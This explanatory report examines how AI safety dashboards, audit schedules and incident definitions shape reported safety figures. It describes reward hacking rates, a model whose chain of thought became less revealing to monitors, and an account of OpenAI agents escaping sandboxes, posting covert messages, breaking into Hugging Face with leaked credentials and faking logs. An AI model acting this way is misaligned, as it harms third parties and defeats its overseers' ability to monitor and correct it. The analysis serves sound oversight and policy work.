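Marrowby's safety dashboard shows how often the agent hands an urgent call to staff too late. Suppose this figure falls from 9% in spring to 4% in summer. The agent may have become better at recognising urgent calls. But the 4% might have been measured before a bad software update. Marrowby might now count a call as late after ten minutes instead of five, or it might have calculated the rate in several defensible ways and reported the lowest. It might have left out calls in languages other than English, or report accurately only in the months when the supplier checks.

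### Who controls the figures

In May 2025 OpenAI opened a public dashboard, the *Safety evaluations hub*, which let visitors compare the company's models on four kinds of test: refusing disallowed content, resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training), avoiding factual errors, and following the right instructions when instructions conflict. The hub gave two scores for disallowed content, one for avoiding unsafe answers and one for answering harmless requests, so a model couldn't score well on both by refusing everything.

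OpenAI described the hub as a snapshot covering a subset of its tests. The company chose which tests to show, wrote the policy that defined an unsafe answer, ran the automatic grader and decided when to replace a test that had become too easy. Such choices are unavoidable, and a developer may well make them sensibly, but a visitor to the hub could not tell how different choices would have changed the figures.

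OpenAI publishes its newer results in system cards, the long safety reports that accompany its models. By September 2026 the company's safety page linked to a "deployment safety hub", according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas. In November, its *Deployment safety* page was a list of system cards and addenda.

Safety trends are hard to follow from one system card to the next. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and test sets change. OpenAI had dropped two older tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) because recent models scored close to the maximum. It also corrected some of Astra's health scores 19 days after publication, after finding that it had configured the test wrongly. The card has a public change log. It also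 shows new results for some older models beside Astra's, and comparing these is much more reliable than comparing scores from different cards.

A figure can also improve because problems have become harder to detect. OpenAI simulated how Astra would behave on internal tasks in Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misaligned behaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI identified this behaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling this reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from less revealing reasoning.

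That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Astra also did better when testers looked at its actions. In one test, they planted forbidden shortcuts near very hard hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcuts in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI disclosed both the improvement and the loss of visibility, so this isn't a case of gaming. But a dashboard that tracked only the flag count would have shown the improvement without the loss of visibility.

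In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a dashboard run independently of model developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that it covers 17 benchmarks, including prompt injection and reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a good score). Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. Even a low rate matters for agents that have many chances to cheat every day, and Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, wants rates very close to zero.

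Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has business ties to the companies it ranks. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among Gray Swan's customers, and reports that Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The published results don't obviously favour customers, since models from Google and xAI were among the worst cheaters. The model most vulnerable to prompt injection came from Nvidia, which developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Gray Swan.

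An outside tracker stops a developer from choosing its own figures, but the result still depends on the tracker's tasks and definitions. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's tests, which put it sixth. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the same model had the best score on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, with a cheating rate of 11%. A company could accurately quote either the lower rate from Gray Swan or the first place on CheatBench, depending on which it wanted to show.

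### A simulation of repeated audits

Most dashboards report the same measures repeatedly, and an auditor checks only some of the reports. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate what a company can do in that position. The company reports one figure, a share between 0 and 1 where higher is better, in each of 12 periods. This would take six years at the six-monthly pace that EU law sets for the largest online platforms. At Marrowby, the figure could be the share of urgent calls that reach staff on time. The true share varies slightly from one period to the next.

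In an audited period, the auditor learns the true share and compares it with the reported share r. The auditor objects if

|r − true share| > ε + 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

Here n is the number of cases the report covers, and ε is any extra tolerance the auditor allows, which is zero in the main runs. The square-root term allows for chance, since an honest company's estimate of the share from a random sample of n cases will usually fall within this margin. The margin shrinks as n grows.

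Suppose the auditor checks every third period, four times in all. Over 30 runs of the simulation, the average results were:

| What the company does | Periods that pass before the auditor objects |
|---|---|
| Reports the true figure from two periods ago | 6.4 |
| Adds five percentage points every time | 2.0 |
| Makes five estimates each time and reports the highest | 2.7 |
| Adds five points and covers 100 cases instead of 1,000 | never |
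| Adds five points, but only in periods without an audit | never |

(The averages count a run without any objection as 12. The row on covering fewer cases comes from runs that started with a true share of 30%, because this simulated company cuts its sample only when the true share is below 40%.)

Late reporting gained the company almost nothing here because the true share was as likely to rise as to fall. An old figure sometimes looked better than the current one and sometimes worse, so the average error was close to zero. If a system is steadily getting worse, an old figure always makes it look better than it is. With six-month periods, a two-period lag would also hide the effects of a bad release for a year.

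### Convenient definitions

Adding five points every time represents a company that keeps using one favourable definition. The auditor objects at the first audit because 0.05 is well above the margin of about 0.031 for 1,000 cases, but the objection has no consequences in the simulation, so the company continues. Burnat and Davidson measure the remaining misstatement by multiplying its size by the number of cases covered and summing over the unaudited periods. With eight unaudited periods, the total is 8 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 400. If the auditor checks only once in the 12 periods, it is 550.

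This is often harder to catch than the simulation suggests, because the simulation has one true value that the auditor knows. When people disagree about the definition, there may be no such value. For example, OpenAI adjusts scores for length on HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions, because longer answers tend to score higher by having more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. Astra scores higher than GPT-5.5 with the adjustment (58.3 to 56.5) but lower without it (56.9 to 58.4).

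The adjustment seems reasonable, since a developer could otherwise raise its score by making the model wordier. It also favours the newer model. OpenAI publishes the scores with and without the adjustment, along with the average answer length and the size of the penalty, so readers who dislike the adjustment can use the unadjusted scores. The incident counts on some dashboards also depend on definitions.

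### Publishing the best of several results

A company can also make several honest estimates and report the best one. In the simulation, the company makes five estimates that scatter around the true share with a standard deviation of 0.04. The highest of the five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations too high, or between four and five percentage points. The exaggeration comes entirely from choosing the best result, as it did when Marrowby released the luckiest of 20 equally safe versions.

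A company that picks its best estimate is harder to catch fairly than one that exaggerates by a fixed amount, because the size of its error varies. In the simulation, when an auditor made four checks, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, 16.5% of honest companies drew at least one objection over the 12 periods. The standard correction for several checks widens the margin for 1,000 cases from about 0.031 to about 0.040 and cuts that share to 4%. But the company that picks its best estimate then goes undetected for an average of 4.2 periods instead of 2.7.

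*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documented selective publication on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Some developers could test several unreleased versions privately and leave the disappointing results unpublished. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025. If 27 versions were all equally good, the luckiest would typically score about two standard errors above the average. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. Chatbot Arena votes measure preference, not safety, but a safety leaderboard with the same rules would have the same weakness.

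They also found that the largest developers received much more of the site's data than others did. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) shared less than a third. Adding this data to a model's training material more than doubled the model's win rate on a test that resembles the leaderboard.

LMArena replied that the paper's simulations were flawed and that LMArena had published information about private testing since March 2024. It said its policy already prevents developers from simply reporting their highest test score, because it lists only the score of the model they release. Armand Joulin of Google DeepMind disputed one of the paper's figures, saying Google had submitted only one Gemma 3 model for private testing. Sara Hooker, one of the paper's authors, promised a correction.

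LMArena's reply is fairly convincing about luck, because a lucky start fades once a released model collects fresh votes. It is less convincing when a developer uses private tests to find the version that voters like best, because that advantage lasts. Meta's second-ranked leaderboard entry for Llama 4 was a version tuned for conversation, which the company had labelled experimental. When LMArena tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as expected, and updated the policy. After the paper appeared, LMArena said it would also change how it selects models for comparison, but it rejected the proposal to publish scores for unreleased versions.

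Developers can reduce the problem by publishing the whole range of results. A model's score often depends on how much reasoning it does before answering, and a developer could report only the score from the most flattering setting. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI shows how performance changes across levels of reasoning effort instead of giving a single score.

### Covering fewer people

The most effective move in the simulation that needs no knowledge of the audit dates is to shrink the report. Suppose 50% of Marrowby's urgent calls reach staff on time, but Marrowby reports 55%. If the report covers 1,000 calls, the auditor's margin is

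1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

and a five-point misstatement is clearly outside it. If the report covers only 100 calls, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.098

and the same misstatement fits comfortably inside. Auditing every period would not help, because each report would pass on its own. Burnat and Davidson prove this for any misstatement that lies between the two margins, provided that the auditor relies on this rule alone.

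The smaller report also changes who bears the misstatement. With audits every third period, a company that covers all 1,000 cases and adds five points has a covered exposure of 400, as before, and an excluded exposure of zero, because the report leaves nobody out. When the company cuts its report to 100 cases, the covered exposure falls to 39, but the excluded exposure, which is the same misstatement multiplied by the number of people left out, rises to 534. Someone who looked only at the people in the report would see a tenfold improvement. The two exposures should not be added, because only the excluded exposure includes the audited periods, and neither estimates actual harm.

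A minimum sample size is a simple repair. If the auditor objects to any report on fewer than 500 cases, this company gets caught at the first audit. A company that responds by covering exactly 500 cases has a margin of about 0.044, which is too small to hide five points. But the rule also fails honest small organisations. A rural energy supplier that receives only 300 urgent calls in six months would fail every audit, however accurate its reports. Burnat and Davidson suggest looking at how the sample size changes over time. A fall from 1,000 cases to 100 needs an explanation, while a steady 300 probably does not.

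They also tried an auditor who starts with two planned checks but becomes suspicious after seeing a gap of more than four points and audits every later period. This works quite well against a company that adds five points to full-sized reports, and the covered exposure falls to 200. Against the company with the small reports, the auditor sees the gap and audits eight periods, but never formally objects because each gap is still within the margin.

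The simulated auditor misses a steady five-point gap only because the rule judges each report separately. A real auditor could pool the reports. Four reports on 100 fresh cases each give 400 cases, for which the margin is about 0.049, so the gap would just exceed it. With eight reports, the margin would be about 0.035.

On the other hand, the formula is too favorable to a company that picks its own cases. It accounts for chance in a random sample, but nothing requires Marrowby to choose its 100 calls at random. If Marrowby reports on calls from weekday mornings, when the phones are quiet, the share could be accurate for those calls and far too high for the rest. An auditor can check for this by drawing the sample from the full list of calls.

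### Honest reports in audited periods

A company that knows the audit dates can report accurately in those periods and exaggerate in the others. None of the five audit policies in the simulation caught this, and the covered exposure stayed between 400 and 550. The suspicious auditor did no better because it saw nothing suspicious. Choosing the dates at random helped only when the auditor kept them secret.

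A company might change its behaviour as well as its reports. If Marrowby puts extra staff on the phones in every audited month, customers get better service in those months and the figures for them are accurate. The error is assuming that the other months are similar.

### How often companies do this

Burnat and Davidson use only synthetic data, so their results don't measure how common any of these moves is. They chose a five-point misstatement and a tenfold cut in the sample because those values make the moves work. With a smaller cut, the auditor would have caught the same company. The simulated companies also have no costs, profits or reputations, so the simulation can't show whether a real company would find it worthwhile to shrink a report or exploit an audit schedule.

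The closest real evidence comes from social media. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to submit a record of each moderation decision, such as removing a post, to a public database. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable part of the data was inconsistent, and X (formerly Twitter) had the most inconsistencies.

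As Burnat and Davidson point out, the analysis does not identify intent, so it does not show that X or any other platform was gaming the database. Trujillo and colleagues also found that the database's structure did not fully suit what platforms needed to report, which could produce mismatches even if no one was trying to mislead. The analysis does show that self-reported figures can be unreliable even when the law requires them and anyone can inspect them. It also demonstrates a fairly easy check, which is to compare what a company has told different audiences about the same events.

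### When one score combines several

People who run dashboards often combine several measures into one composite score, because a single number is easier to follow. The composite can rise while its most serious component gets worse, even if every figure is accurate. Suppose Marrowby and the energy supplier agree on the following weights:

| Measure | Weight | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds handled correctly | 40% | 90 | 96 |
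| Customers who do not complain | 40% | 88 | 95 |
| Urgent calls handed over on time | 20% | 95 | 85 |
| **Composite score** | | **90.2** | **93.4** |

In this invented example, the composite rises by 3.2 points and Marrowby gets its bonus, but the share of urgent calls that reach staff late rises from 5% to 15%. If there are 200 urgent calls a season, 30 people who may be smelling gas wait too long, up from 10.

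With equal weights, the composite would still have risen, from 91 to 92. Urgent calls would need about 40% of the weight, with the rest split evenly between refunds and complaints, before the score fell. The weights also affect where Marrowby's engineers spend their time. One more point on refunds adds 0.4 to the composite and one more point on urgent calls adds 0.2, so the engineers will work on refunds unless urgent calls are much easier to improve. This is the multitask problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, except that the dashboard includes the neglected work but gives it less weight.

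The Astra system card contains a small real example. OpenAI tested how often the model caused unintended harm in simulated workplaces, with and without a policy telling it when to ask the user for confirmation. With the policy, the overall rate of bad outcomes fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, mainly because unauthorised transactions became rarer. But the rate of data exfiltration (sending data where it should not go) rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. A difference that small may well be noise. Readers can see the increase only because OpenAI published the component rates alongside the overall rate.

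The choice of categories matters as much as the weights, since a danger without a category can't lower the score. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a leaderboard from an independent benchmarking company, uses a list of risks that Nvidia and Microsoft developed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. Both companies make AI models, so they know a good deal about the risks but also have an interest in which ones the index measures.

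The energy supplier could set a separate limit for late urgent calls. For example, Marrowby would lose its whole bonus if more than 5% of urgent calls were late, whatever its composite score. Good refund figures could then no longer make up for late gas calls. But Marrowby would also have a stronger reason to change what counts as urgent.

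## How do definitions decide what counts as an AI incident?

Suppose Marrowby's records for one year contain 200 occasions on which its agent did something unsafe, such as telling a caller who smelled gas to wait for an email. Whether the regulator hears about 200 events or one depends on the incident taxonomy. In this invented example, five fairly ordinary rules are enough to get from one figure to the other:

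| Rule | Events removed | Events left |
|---|---|---|
| Start with every unsafe action on record | – | 200 |
| Leave out anything that happened in testing | 120 | 80 |
| Leave out events that harmed nobody | 60 | 20 |
| Leave out events caused mainly by staff or other software | 9 | 11 |
| Leave out anything less than "serious" | 7 | 4 |
| Count events with the same cause once | 3 | 1 |

All five rules are defensible. Engineers test the agent to make it fail, so test failures are partly a sign that they are doing their job. If one bad update misdirected four calls, arguably only one thing went wrong. But near misses can warn of harm that hasn't happened yet, and the rule about harm excludes all of them. The rules also leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them. When the agent gives bad advice and a tired employee fails to correct it, Marrowby's staff decide which of the two was the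 main cause, and they know which answer leads to an investigation.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined the agents to sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. The sandboxes had no internet access but could connect to Artifactory, an internal service for installing software packages.

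OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble back to May, when agents that were supposed to work separately during training runs began leaving each other messages in Artifactory. The agents then found a way to make Artifactory access the internet for them. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages. The people leading the response didn't know what the messages meant, and the hacking tests resumed.

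By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Many of them were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and they started looking for the answers on other companies' systems. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face passwords and keys that users had left exposed online. Two days later, agents had administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

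Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. OpenAI made the connection the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

Depending on the taxonomy, all this could count as one incident or as four: the first unauthorised internet access, the crash, the attack on Hugging Face and a separate takeover of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The cause is also disputed. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented many of these incidents, whereas OpenAI blames a combination of weak controls and models that improved faster than it expected. If a regulator asked only for incidents caused by AI, a company could classify some of them as computer security incidents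 instead.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

California has had a law on such incidents since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

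- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
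- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. It must do so "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The breach injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage, so only the fourth kind could apply. At a state assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

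The lawyers Arnold and Llerena find the answer much less clear in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (July 2026), where they examine the conditions of the fourth category one at a time.

The first is deception. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. This looks deceptive, but they may have just been using every means available, and in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Stronger evidence came out in late August, about two weeks after Snow testified, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

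The second condition concerns the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the wording excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena know, nobody designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. OpenAI's later account strengthens their reading, since the message board and the unauthorised internet access began during training, not during an evaluation.

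Arnold and Llerena think the third condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the damage it could do, and this breach did not come close to causing mass injury. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically covers models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and these agents did both. OpenAI itself calls the breach a "warning shot" and writes that today's capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. The emergency office's conclusion is defensible, but the law's wording doesn't require it.

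New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would probably not have helped. Arnold and Llerena report that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically, so an event that falls outside the definition in one state also falls outside it in the other two.

They also object that the test is circular. A state agency usually needs detailed information to judge whether a model was deceptive or whether the risk has gone up, but these laws entitle it to a report only if the answer is already yes. The developer makes that judgement first. SB 53 requires it to explain why an incident qualifies, but not to disclose incidents it thinks don't qualify. Members of the public can also file reports, though the office may choose not to review them. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with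 SB 53.

An official report would have added little in this case. It needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and the public can't request it under California's public records law. OpenAI voluntarily published far more detail. The threshold will matter more when a company prefers not to disclose an incident. It also affects the official record, because from January 2027 the emergency office must send the legislature an anonymised yearly summary of critical safety incidents. Under the office's interpretation, the Hugging Face breach doesn't belong in that summary.

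### How the threshold became narrower

SB 53 was a second attempt, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that it would have covered the breach, though he wrote both bills and is not a neutral judge.

The legislature then narrowed SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September, lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns". One limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. In the version Newsom signed, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, which an early report would presumably be meant to prevent. Other changes removed independent audits that would have started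 in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, three other business groups wanted amendments, and Anthropic supported it. Lobbying over a definition is ordinary politics. It has a similar effect to gaming on the eventual incident count, but calling it gaming would be an exaggeration because no record existed yet for anyone to improve.

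SB 53's definition of "critical safety incident" did not change in the law's first months. In July 2026 Arnold and Llerena quoted its fourth category essentially as Newsom had signed it. By September OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, were calling for SB 53 to be strengthened, according to Mission Local. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, commits OpenAI to pushing for mandatory national safety rules and to supporting state legislation until Congress acts. From 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers SB 53 covers, but this review does not include the definition of "critical safety incident".

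### The German wiki

In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, an old German website for software developers, that spring. The agents made roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI officials knew about the takeover and chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

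OpenAI gave two reasons. The activity didn't amount to a security incident, and it resembled behaviour that the company had already reported.

The first reason depends on what a company counts as a security incident, and outside rules were little help in deciding that. OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents doesn't fit cleanly into either category.

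The second reason makes sense for one purpose but not for another. Repeats are less useful for telling researchers about new kinds of behaviour. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that some types of event may matter less once people understand them. But leaving out repeats makes it impossible to count how often agents escape their limits, because a behaviour that happened 500 times would produce one report, the same as a behaviour that happened once.

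OpenAI has since disclosed more, though it acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after outsiders had reported them, according to Reuters in *The Business Times*. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six incidents. The framework uses "misalignment" for behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, which covers far more than SB 53 does and doesn't require anyone to have suffered harm.

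Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then investigate and decide whether to disclose it, and an employee whom they overrule can take the matter to senior leadership. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes three tracks:

| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | 6 business days |
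| Minor investigation | Some technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, including those that may require telling third parties | No fixed timetable |

The cases that affect outsiders most seriously are likely to go on the track without a deadline. OpenAI has confirmed that the Hugging Face breach would have gone there. There is a good reason to allow delay, since publishing details of an unrepaired weakness could help attackers, and the company may issue a short notice before it finishes investigating. But OpenAI employees choose the track, and a case can also be delayed because they class it as complex.

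The six reports are an example of how little a count of incidents may mean. One concerns an unreleased model that, in summaries of its own work, wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developer's messages. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI found 27 such summaries, which counted as one incident. OpenAI warned that the six reports were not a complete account and that nobody should use them to estimate how often misalignment occurs. That is fair, but it means that a rise or fall in the number of reports wouldn't be evidence about safety.

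### Eighty incidents, according to California

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office considers the breach "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test such models in a flawed environment. The two claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, so Bonta doesn't have to show that the breach was a critical safety incident.

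Bonta called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been quite minor.

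OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement to the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), he cited the company's technical report, the independent report, its stronger safeguards and the new framework as evidence that it takes misalignment seriously. No court had ruled on any of the allegations when IBTimes UK reported on the filing.

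The state's emergency office concluded that the best-known event fell below the reporting threshold, but the state's attorney general listed it among 80. Both may be right, because the emergency office was applying a definition that mostly requires death or injury, while the attorney general was counting losses of control.

### Risk ratings and release labels

Definitions also decide which safeguards a model needs before anyone uses it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy for tracking capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its policy by releasing the model without safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its operators or sabotaging their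 work. The group read the policy as requiring these safeguards whenever a model is rated High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI argued instead that the policy required the safeguards only for a model that combined high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The company accepted that the wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

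SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Clarifying what the old version always meant presumably doesn't count as a change, so a company has a reason to describe a revision as a clarification, though that description may also be accurate.

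Policies written in advance often turn out to be ambiguous, and nothing here shows that OpenAI chose its interpretation in bad faith. But it is awkward for a company to decide what a rating means after giving that rating to a model it wants to release. OpenAI's interpretation would have been easier to trust if the company had published it before rating the model. It also makes the decision depend on long-range autonomy, which is harder to measure than cybersecurity, for which there are many tests.

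Sometimes the label a company gives a model determines whether it publishes a safety report. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model and published its model card, a short safety report, about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both distinctions are real, since an experimental model may change and a full report on a model that adds no new dangerous abilities may be a waste of effort, but the labels made no difference to the risk for someone using either model on the day of its release.

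SB 53 has since closed some of this gap in California. A developer has to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, and "frontier" now depends on how much computing was used in training, including later fine-tuning. This definition is much less flexible than a company's own judgment of what is at the frontier, although outsiders usually can't check the computing figure. The law doesn't list "experimental" models among its exemptions, but it does exempt models that a developer gives to third parties primarily for development or evaluation, and a company might try to describe a public preview that way.

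### What happened with self-driving cars

Regulators have counted failures of self-driving cars for about a decade longer. Companies that tested the cars on California's roads had to report their "disengagements" every year to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A disengagement occurs when the human driver takes over because the technology has failed or because safety requires it. Journalists used the reports to rank the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

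It can be hard to decide whether safety required a driver to take over. A driver may take over because the car is about to hit a cyclist, or because it is being slow at a junction. Apple's report for 2018 shows how much the definition can affect the count. Early on, Apple counted practically every takeover, and recorded about 76,000 disengagements in about 25,000 miles, or three per mile. Partway through the year it began to report only "important disengagements", those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. It then recorded 28 in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles.

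The cars can't have become 6,000 times safer in a few months. Apple explained the change in its report, so it wasn't deceiving the DMV, and the new definition was probably closer to what the rule intended. But a league table of Apple's early figures and another company's would have reflected differences in their definitions more than differences in their cars.

A company could also improve its disengagement figure by testing on easy roads, or by encouraging its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. The reports covered only cars that the state classed as autonomous. Tesla's driver-assistance system requires an attentive driver, so it was not covered, no matter how much of the steering it did. In 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the yearly disengagement report with more specific reports on things like system failures, hard braking and vehicles that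 get stuck.

The federal government counts crashes instead. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving either fully automated driving or driver assistance. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so it still counts if the system hands control back to the driver one second before hitting a wall. Most of the triggers are easy for an outsider to confirm: somebody died or went to hospital, an air bag went off, the car struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or it needed towing.

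In June 2025 NHTSA loosened the order. Companies got five days instead of one to report the more serious crashes. Minor crashes involving automated driving no longer had to be reported unless they caused at least $1,000 of damage. Crashes involving driver assistance no longer counted if the only trigger they met was that the car needed towing. Reported totals would therefore fall after that month even if the crashes themselves had not changed.

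Objective triggers don't protect a count against a change in the rules, but they make it harder for a company to interpret individual cases in its own favor. NHTSA doesn't ask a manufacturer to judge whether a crash demonstrated materially increased risk. A comparable rule for AI agents might require a report whenever an agent gained access to a computer outside its test environment or used a password that nobody had given it. The Hugging Face breach would have met both conditions, and OpenAI would not have had to judge whether there was deception.

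### The case for narrow definitions

A rule like that would generate a lot of reports. When Britain's AISI gave models hacking tasks, the models tried to cheat in between 8% and 14% of runs. If every attempt were reportable, a developer that ran 100,000 such tests a month would have to send California around 10,000 reports, nearly all about shortcuts that did no damage. A small office could easily miss a serious one among them. A rule limited to access outside the test environment would produce far fewer reports, but probably still more than the state receives now.

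Confidentiality is another reason for caution. A useful report on a breach explains how the agents got in, which could help others do the same. It may also contain trade secrets or another company's private data. And if reports lead to lawsuits, companies may look less hard for problems. Similarly, Arnold and Llerena point out that if a duty to report arises only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and the law doesn't say how thorough the assessment must be, the easiest response is to do a poor one or none.

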